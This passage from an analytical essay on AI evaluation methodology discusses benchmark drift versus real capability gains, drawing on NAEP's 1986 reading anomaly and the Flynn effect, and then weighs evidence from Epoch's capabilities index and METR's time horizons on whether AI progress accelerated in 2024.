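| Easy (difficulty −1) | 73% | 82% | 82% |
| Medium (difficulty 0) | 50% | 62% | 62% |
| Hard (difficulty 1) | 27% | 38% | 38% |

No analysis of these scores can separate real growth from difficulty drift. A mixture, such as 0.2 of real growth and 0.3 of drift, fits the scores as well as either alone. More questions or attempts would only make the estimates of the same percentages more precise.

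The two-parameter model can distinguish some drift from growth in ability. In that model, growth raises the log-odds of a correct answer most on questions with high discrimination, so a shift of 0.5 log-odds on every question would look different from growth. But if drift lowered every difficulty by the same amount on the ability scale, it would again be indistinguishable from growth.

Detecting drift in a single question usually depends on assuming that most questions stay equally difficult. If nine questions appear 0.5 units easier in the results and a tenth appears 1.5 units easier, most people would conclude that ability rose by 0.5 and the tenth question leaked. But the results also fit a 1.5-unit rise in ability, with the nine questions each becoming one unit harder. The assumption is sensible when one question stands out, but if most of a benchmark had leaked, people relying on it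 would identify the wrong questions.

Rerunning last year's system would reveal a score change caused by different running conditions, but not one caused by leaked questions. An evaluator needs other evidence to tell a leak from a real gain in capability.

### Fresh questions

An evaluator can write new questions after the new system's training has ended and give them to both systems. If ability grew by 0.5 logits, the new system should score about 62% on fresh questions where the old one scores 50%. If the apparent gain came only from familiarity with the old questions, both should score 50%. With 400 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, so a 12-point gap would be clear. With 100 questions, it is about 7 points, and the result could easily mislead.

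The fresh questions don't have to be as hard as the old ones. If they are 0.5 harder, the old system will score 38%. The new one will also score 38% if it hasn't improved, and 50% if it has. The comparison assumes that the fresh questions test the same skill and that neither system has an advantage on them from training for that style of question.

If the old system is no longer available, the evaluator also has to assume that the fresh questions are as hard as the old ones. If a new system scores 50% on the fresh questions and the old system scored 50% on the old ones, the new system might be no better, or it might be better and the fresh questions harder. "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" describes a careful attempt to match the difficulty of the original ImageNet test set, which still produced harder images.

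### Rewritten questions

Changing the wording or the numbers of the old questions takes less work than writing new ones. If the new system's score falls from 62% to 50% on the rewritten versions, the system may have relied on the original text. The evaluator has to assume that rewriting didn't make the questions harder, but can check this by testing a system that never saw the originals on both versions. If the score stays at 62%, the result is less informative, because a system that has memorised how to solve a problem may recognise the problem when it is reworded.

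Rankings may hold even if scores mislead. In the workshop paper *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, Paul (2026) separates claims about rank, which need only reliable scores, from claims about capability, which require success to carry over beyond the benchmark. Paul predicts that rankings will hold when someone rewrites questions but keeps their structure, and that scores will collapse when the structure changes.

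Across 264,761 paraphrased questions, the rank correlation between models' results was above 0.9. On the measure Paul uses, this means that more than 95% of model pairs kept their order, assuming no ties. However, Paul reports that scores fell on new tests, from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, and from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-Bench Pro. The ranking stayed the same across the two SWE-bench tests. Paul also found that, of two models with perfect scores, one was about 40 times as sensitive to paraphrasing as the other. Rewriting questions can therefore reveal a difference between models that does not show up in their scores on a saturated test.

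The evidence for stable rankings is much better than the evidence for collapse, because a lower score on a successor benchmark could come from harder tasks, skills that didn't carry over, or both. The two ARC-AGI figures also seem to come from different Gemini models, and ARC-AGI-3 changed the format and the scoring. Faulty tests may explain some of the drop on SWE-Bench Pro, since OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

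The paper's rankings are also within cohorts of models, so their stability doesn't establish that scores from different years are comparable. *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models* explains that some rankings hold up because a distortion that affects every model alike can't change their order. A leak that reaches only the newer models can. Paraphrasing a problem also won't expose a system that knows the solution however the problem is worded.

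### An outside criterion

A second test, or a result from the real world, can show whether a gain is more than familiarity with one benchmark. *One Approach to Detecting the Invariance of Proficiency Standards Over Time* explains that drift in a test is difficult to detect from changes in its own scores, but feasible to detect with a second test that hasn't drifted. Researchers have used NAEP in this way to check the results of American states' own tests. When a state used its test for decisions with serious consequences, NAEP results often didn't confirm the gains on the state test. Schools had a reason to raise scores on the state test in particular, so this pattern suggests that some of the gains didn't carry over to other tests.

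For AI, the criterion might be the share of real software faults that a system repairs without help. The evaluator has to assume that this measure hasn't drifted too, which may not be true. If programmers give a better system harder faults to repair, its success rate could stay level while its ability grows.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

NAEP could serve as an outside criterion only if its own scale stayed constant, and in 1986 the scale of its reading test did not. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes an apparently substantial fall in the scores of 9- and 17-year-olds and a slight rise for 13-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that this was apparently the first such abnormal result in the survey's 18 years.

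Beaton and colleagues ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control, but not changes to the test itself. They concluded that existing data could not show how much those changes had contributed. The comparison between 1984 and 1986 therefore could not separate any change in pupils' reading from the effect of the changes in the test, much as in the example where every question becomes easier.

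NAEP solved this by collecting new data. In 1988 it gave the 1984 version of the test to one group of pupils and the 1986 version to a comparable group. The two groups should have read equally well on average, so any difference between their scores came from the test. The evaluators could then use that difference to correct the 1986 results, assuming the changes to the test had the same effect in 1986 as in 1988.

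Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) published the analysis in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. According to Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, they concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. The large drop probably occurred because the questions appeared in a different context. The original results had shown a slight rise for 13-year-olds, so the changes apparently affected the ages differently, and subtracting the same figure from every score would not have corrected the trend.

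It remains a little unclear how much of the drop the test caused. Kolen blames the procedures alone, while Zwick says changes in the order and context of questions were partly responsible. NAEP again decided not to publish the 1986 results because nobody fully understood them. The 1990 report summed up the lesson as "When measuring change, do not change the measure," and recommended using new questions for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

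The investigation happened because the result was surprising. Someone quoted by Education Week (1988) complained that the assessment is "not doing us much good" if people look for other explanations whenever a surprise appears. The complaint is fair, because if changes in the test had produced a modest rise instead, officials might have published it as good news. AI evaluators are likewise tempted to audit a benchmark when scores stall but not when they rise as expected. They would treat both results alike if they followed a rule fixed in advance, such as checking every revision of the benchmark on the same systems.

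NAEP afterwards split into two assessments. The main one can change as teaching changes, while the long-term one keeps the same booklets and procedures and supports comparisons back to 1970. Kolen points out that this stability left the long-term reading and writing tests following plans from 1983–84, although experts' views of what schools should teach had changed substantially. The two assessments sometimes gave different results, with the main one showing larger relative gains in high-school writing.

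Kolen favours either making small periodic updates to the long-term test or using a single test and giving its old and new versions side by side whenever it changes. AI evaluators can run such overlaps more easily than schools can, because the same system can take both versions without remembering the first. But they would have to keep a long-term benchmark private, or systems would learn its answers. Even a private benchmark would eventually become too easy.

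### Did people become more intelligent?

Average scores on intelligence tests rose in many countries during the twentieth century. In the Netherlands, young men tested for military service in 1982 scored about 20 IQ points higher than those tested in 1952. Psychologists call such gains the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented them in 14 countries. In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) asked whether changes in the abilities that the tests are meant to measure can explain such gains.

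They used a method called multigroup confirmatory factor analysis, which fits the same statistical model to people tested in different years. In its simplest form, the model for each part of a test is

$$\text{score} = \text{intercept} + \text{loading} \times \text{ability} + \text{error}$$

The loading says how strongly that part depends on ability, and the intercept is the average score at an ability of zero. If both stay the same over the years, a rise in ability should raise every part in proportion to its loading. These are invented results for a rise of 5 units in ability:

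| Part of the test | Loading | Expected gain | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1.0 | 5 | 5 |
| Arithmetic | 0.8 | 4 | 4 |
| Puzzles | 0.5 | 2.5 | 9 |

Puzzle scores rose by 6.5 points more than the growth in ability explains, so the puzzle intercept must have changed. Two people of equal ability, one from each period, would get different puzzle scores. The total rose by 18 points, and the growth in ability explains only 11.5 of them.

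Wicherts and colleagues examined Dutch results on an adult intelligence test from 1967 to 1999, an aptitude test from 1984 to 1995, and a children's test from 1982 to 1993. They also reanalysed two sets of other researchers' published results. Measurement invariance did not hold. Some parts of the tests, but not all, showed uniform bias, meaning that people from one period scored higher than equally able people from the other by the same amount at every level of ability.

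This is good evidence that the gains in IQ scores can't be read directly as gains in intelligence. It doesn't rule out that some people became more intelligent, and the failure of invariance doesn't by itself reveal the cause. Like every analysis of test scores alone, the method also can't distinguish a real rise in ability from people becoming more familiar with every part of the test in exact proportion to its loading.

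Evaluators could apply a similar test to AI by checking whether benchmark questions keep their relative difficulty from one generation of systems to the next. They would need results for each question, which is another reason for the public records Jiang and colleagues want. However, they would have far fewer test-takers than psychologists do, and the results wouldn't be independent because many AI models share training data or descend from one another.

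A failure would also be hard to interpret. If new systems are much better at reasoning but only slightly better at recalling facts, reasoning questions will become relatively easier even without any leaks. The failure would still be useful, because it would show that a single ability score no longer describes the change.

### When developers withdraw old models

Rerunning old systems is the simplest way to check a revised benchmark, but evaluators can do it only while the systems are available. Most leading models run on their developers' computers. Once a developer shuts a model down, nobody outside can test it on new questions or in a new harness.

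When METR revised its time horizons in January 2026, some of the models it had measured before were no longer available. Its trend since 2019 still relies on unrevised horizons for the earliest models, including GPT-3.5.

If the revision would have cut GPT-3.5's horizon by the same factor as it cut one GPT-4 version's, the reused figure is about 2.4 times too high for the new scale, or about eight months of progress at METR's long-run doubling rate. The true error could be smaller or in the other direction, because GPT-3.5 mostly succeeds at shorter tasks, which the revision may have affected differently. METR could settle this by rerunning GPT-3.5, but only if the original model still exists and METR can access it.

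Saved answers from an old system are only a partial anchor. An evaluator can regrade them after correcting an answer key, but can't use them to find out how the system would have done on questions it never received or with tools it never had. Models with public weights, the numbers that define a trained model, are better anchors because anyone with enough computing power can keep running them. GPT-2's weights are public, but it is too weak for most current tests to measure.

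For other models, evaluators have to create the overlap by running new tests on the models before developers withdraw them. Developers could also give evaluators lasting access to retired models. If neither happens, a claim that today's systems are far ahead of a withdrawn model may well be true, but evaluators can no longer run the best experiment for checking it.

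## Whether AI progress sped up in 2024

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* treats this as a real change in the pace of AI progress. METR's time horizons also start to grow faster in 2024. Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that changes in the tests could have produced both results.

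### The break in Epoch's index

Epoch AI started with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It tried 5,000 possible break dates. For each one, it fitted two straight lines that met on that date, then chose the date whose lines had the smallest errors.

| | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
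| Growth after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The bent line scored better than a single straight one on both AIC (43.6 against 48.8) and BIC (47.0 against 50.4), two standard measures that reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. Lower scores are better. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line scored better 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC. Epoch did not compare it with a smooth exponential curve, which would mean gradual acceleration without a break at any particular date.

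This comparison slightly overstates the evidence for the bend because it counts the break date as one ordinary parameter, although a search through thousands of dates will often find a bend that fits well by chance. A rough correction is to count the date as three parameters. AIC then still slightly favours the bend (47.6, against 48.8 for the straight line), but BIC favours the straight line (50.4, against 52.6 for the bend).

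Growth before the break was also uneven. In Epoch's data, the record rose from 109 in December 2021 to 126 in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, but had only reached 127 by February 2024. The contrast with later years therefore depends heavily on one flat year and on the accuracy of GPT-4's score. Epoch reports that leaving out the sparse data from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions, but doing so doesn't remove the flat year.

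Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted results up to six months ahead. On three measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), curves that included a speed-up predicted better than a single straight line. The conclusion held when Epoch smoothed the gaps between records to keep frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

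The best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML, showed no speed-up.

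With data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates growth at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. Reasoning models could have caused the speed-up even though the first ones came out in September 2024, after the whole 90% interval for the break date. The earlier method forced its two lines to meet, so a sudden step in September could look like a bend several months earlier. In the newer analysis, the reasoning line starts almost 5 points above the other, and the two would cross in about February 2024 if extended backwards.

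The faster growth has lasted. Epoch's line implied a record of about 168 in November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month. This is good evidence that growth did not slow in 2026, but it doesn't show what happened in 2024. The mix of tests was also still changing, and Bogaart and colleagues reported in July 2026 that the index now included seven more benchmarks.

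### METR's doubling times

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow depends on the starting year and on the version of its tasks. These are the doubling times in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), with 95% confidence intervals where METR gives them:

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
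| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Horizons that double every 196 days grow 3.6-fold a year, while horizons that double every 89 days grow 17-fold. The change in pace is larger than the table shows, because the series since 2019 includes the fast recent years. But when Epoch applied its break-point method to horizons from the original tasks, it found a speed-up of only 40%, starting in October 2024.

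The missing intervals since 2024 matter because the data are thin. *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that the leading systems passed through in 2025. An independent refit, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reaches the conclusion in its title. One of the original paper's main authors still believes in its core results but warns in a METR note (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

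Later corrections have not removed the faster trend. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the regularisation fix of March 2026 cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and horizons in the series had doubled seven or eight times since 2024. Poleg, who charts METR's published results, gives later fitted doubling times of about 188 days for the full series and 129 days since 2023.

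### The case for a real change

Reasoning models are a plausible cause of the speed-up. Over a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers during training, and let models do much more computation on each question. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing power.

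METR also made something close to an advance prediction. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* suggested in March 2025 that the trend might have accelerated in 2024, and models released over the rest of that year kept up the faster pace. Epoch, by contrast, looked for its 2024 break after the fact.

The claim does reasonably well on three of the other conditions for comparing dates. The ECI combines easy and hard tests, which leaves room for scores to rise in both periods. METR's tasks also had room in 2024, although METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. METR's results also have anchors, because METR tested GPT-4 and its successors on the same revised tasks. The acceleration doesn't depend on one choice of scale, since it appears in the ECI, in the logarithm of the time horizon and in the raw share of METR's tasks that models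 complete.

Keeping test conditions constant is harder. METR found that changing its harness made little difference, but the ECI includes outside scores from varying harnesses. Reasoning models are also designed to use more computation on each question. This extra computation is part of the improvement for a customer who wants to know what current AI can do, but it inflates the speed-up for someone who wants to know how much better models have become with equal computation.

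That leaves measurement invariance, and Lewis's explanation is a challenge to it.

### Lewis's explanation

From 2024 onwards, researchers released many new benchmarks, most of them testing mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the areas where reasoning models are strongest. Lewis argues that these benchmarks may have tilted the ECI towards those models' strengths.

A hypothetical example shows how this could create a speed-up. Suppose older tests depend 80% on general knowledge and 20% on reasoning, while newer tests depend 20% on general knowledge and 80% on reasoning. Knowledge grows by 1 unit each period. The joined series uses the older tests in the first period and the newer tests in the second.

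| Growth in reasoning | Old tests throughout | New tests throughout | Joined series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units in both periods | 1.4, then 1.4 | 2.6, then 2.6 | 1.4, then 2.6 |
| 1 unit, then 3 units | 1.0, then 1.4 | 1.0, then 2.6 | 1.0, then 2.6 |

In the first row, the joined series speeds up by 86%, although neither skill grew faster than before. In the second row, reasoning did speed up, and the tests differ only in how much that adds to overall progress.

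If the ECI had tilted in this way, the statistical model would estimate higher abilities for the new systems and higher discrimination for the new benchmarks. Lewis refitted the index and found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have on average about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones, or about 2 times without regularisation.

Lewis sees a similar break in METR's tasks. Witkin counts 66 SWAA tasks and 97 longer HCAST tasks in the original set of 170, with the HCAST tasks taking people between about a minute and 30 hours. The longer tasks probably have higher discrimination, as Lewis argued about Opus 4.6. If a system's reliability on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60%. Lewis finds that the share of tasks solved starts to climb faster at about 25%, roughly where SWAA ends and HCAST begins.

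If he is right, the agreement between the ECI and METR is much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that a real speed-up would bend each measure 90% of the time, and that flaws in the tests would bend each one 30% of the time without a speed-up. If the flaws are independent, both measures are nine times as likely to bend with a real speed-up as without one. If a single flaw affects both, they are only three times as likely to bend, and the second measure adds no evidence. The mathematics index adds little either way, because it shares benchmarks with the ECI.

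### How well the explanation fits

Lewis calls his analysis ad hoc and far from conclusive. He compared simple averages before and after an arbitrary date, did not weight benchmarks by how often people use them, and had to look up some release dates himself. He also says the pattern could have other causes. The newer benchmarks may really be more discriminating, in which case the ECI correctly accounts for this. Or older benchmarks may only look less discriminating because most of the models tested are recent and score near the ceiling on them.

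His explanation is weaker for METR than for the ECI. All the models from GPT-4 onwards took the same revised tasks, so the test did not shift towards reasoning partway through that series. A steeper success curve can also cross 50% at the same task length, so higher discrimination would change the trend only by causing METR's fit to misestimate that length. In Lewis's Opus 4.6 example, this error was about 25%, or less than half a doubling, in a series that had doubled about eight times since the start of 2024.

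The timing doesn't fit Lewis's explanation well either. In the results from METR's original tasks that Epoch AI reproduces, GPT-4 had already reached 36% of the total score in March 2023, and its horizon of about 5 minutes was past the seam. Over the year before October 2024, the best horizon rose from 8.6 to 30 minutes, doubling every 196 days, exactly the long-run rate. Over the following 13 months it reached 289 minutes, doubling every 121 days. Lewis's explanation is more plausible on the revised tasks, because GPT-4's horizon on them is shorter and closer to the seam.

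The flat range that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes doesn't explain the timing either. Any burst of growth it caused should have ended once horizons passed 30 minutes, but growth on the original tasks sped up at that point.

For the ECI, the explanation remains a serious possibility, but the models that Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning complicate both sides' accounts. The record among these models rose by only 0.3 points in the year before February 2024 and by 11 points in the year after. Reasoning models can't have caused that rise directly, and a tilt towards reasoning tests should have helped non-reasoning models less. Developers may have been improving their models' mathematics and coding before they released reasoning models. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 121 to 130 in Epoch AI's data. If its true value is near 121, the first year was not flat.

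### WeirdML as a comparison

Lewis treats WeirdML as something like a negative control because it is a single test with lower discrimination than most. If changes in the tests caused the bend, WeirdML's results shouldn't show one, and a single straight line did fit them best.

Epoch AI has two other explanations. One is that WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in their recent reinforcement learning. The other is that only about a year of WeirdML data comes from before reasoning models. If five record-setting models were spread evenly over that year and their scores scattered by 2 points around the trend, the standard error of the growth rate would be about 2.5 points a year. A true rate of 8 points a year could easily be measured as 4 or 12, so even a near-doubling might not show up in the data.

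The WeirdML result is therefore some evidence against a speed-up on every kind of task. It doesn't distinguish Lewis's explanation from a real speed-up confined to the skills that developers trained hardest. Epoch warns that its three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers, and that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way. A real but uneven speed-up seems most likely, mainly because METR's trend is hard to attribute to the seam, but the 90% figure is not a reliable measure of its size.

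### Analyses that would separate the explanations

Three analyses could do better, because the explanations predict different results:

| Analysis | Changed tests caused the bend | AI sped up in mathematics and coding | AI sped up generally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit the ECI on benchmarks from one period | Straight lines, perhaps with different slopes | Bends where benchmarks test those skills | Bends in every set |
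| Run a fixed panel of items on old and new models | Steady growth in each field | Bends in those fields only | Bends in every field |
| Give SWAA and HCAST separate discriminations | METR's bend shrinks or disappears | The bend remains | The bend remains |

The refit takes the least work because the scores already exist. An analyst would fit the index once with only the benchmarks from before 2024 and once with only the later ones. Lewis didn't try this because smaller sets of data are noisier, and the noise could hide a real bend. New models also score near the maximum on many old benchmarks, and few old models have been tested on the new ones. Finding the bend in both fits would be strong evidence against his explanation, but not finding it would be much weaker evidence in his favor.

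The fixed panel would be the most convincing. An evaluator would choose private questions of widely varying difficulty in several fields and give them all to models from 2023 to 2026 in the same harness. Running the reasoning models again with a small compute budget would show how much of the gain comes from extra computation. Ten models from each side of the break would usually be enough to distinguish a gain of 8 points a year from one of 15, if the models were spread over 18 months and their scores scattered by 2 points around the trend. The main obstacle is access to old models. METR could run an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks only because it did so before they were withdrawn.

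METR's results need a different statistical model. Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, notes that METR's original model lets discrimination vary between AI models but not between tasks, so it can't represent the difference Lewis describes. An analyst could add a separate discrimination value for each task set and check whether the trend since 2023 straightens.

Dropping SWAA would be simpler but would lose a lot of data. An author of METR's paper explains in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that the fully private tasks are too hard for any model before GPT-4. Using only 32 of the original 170 tasks would also make the error bars about 2.3 times as wide. The series would still cover the years in dispute, 2023 to 2025, but with error bars that wide, a straight line and a bent one might fit it equally well.
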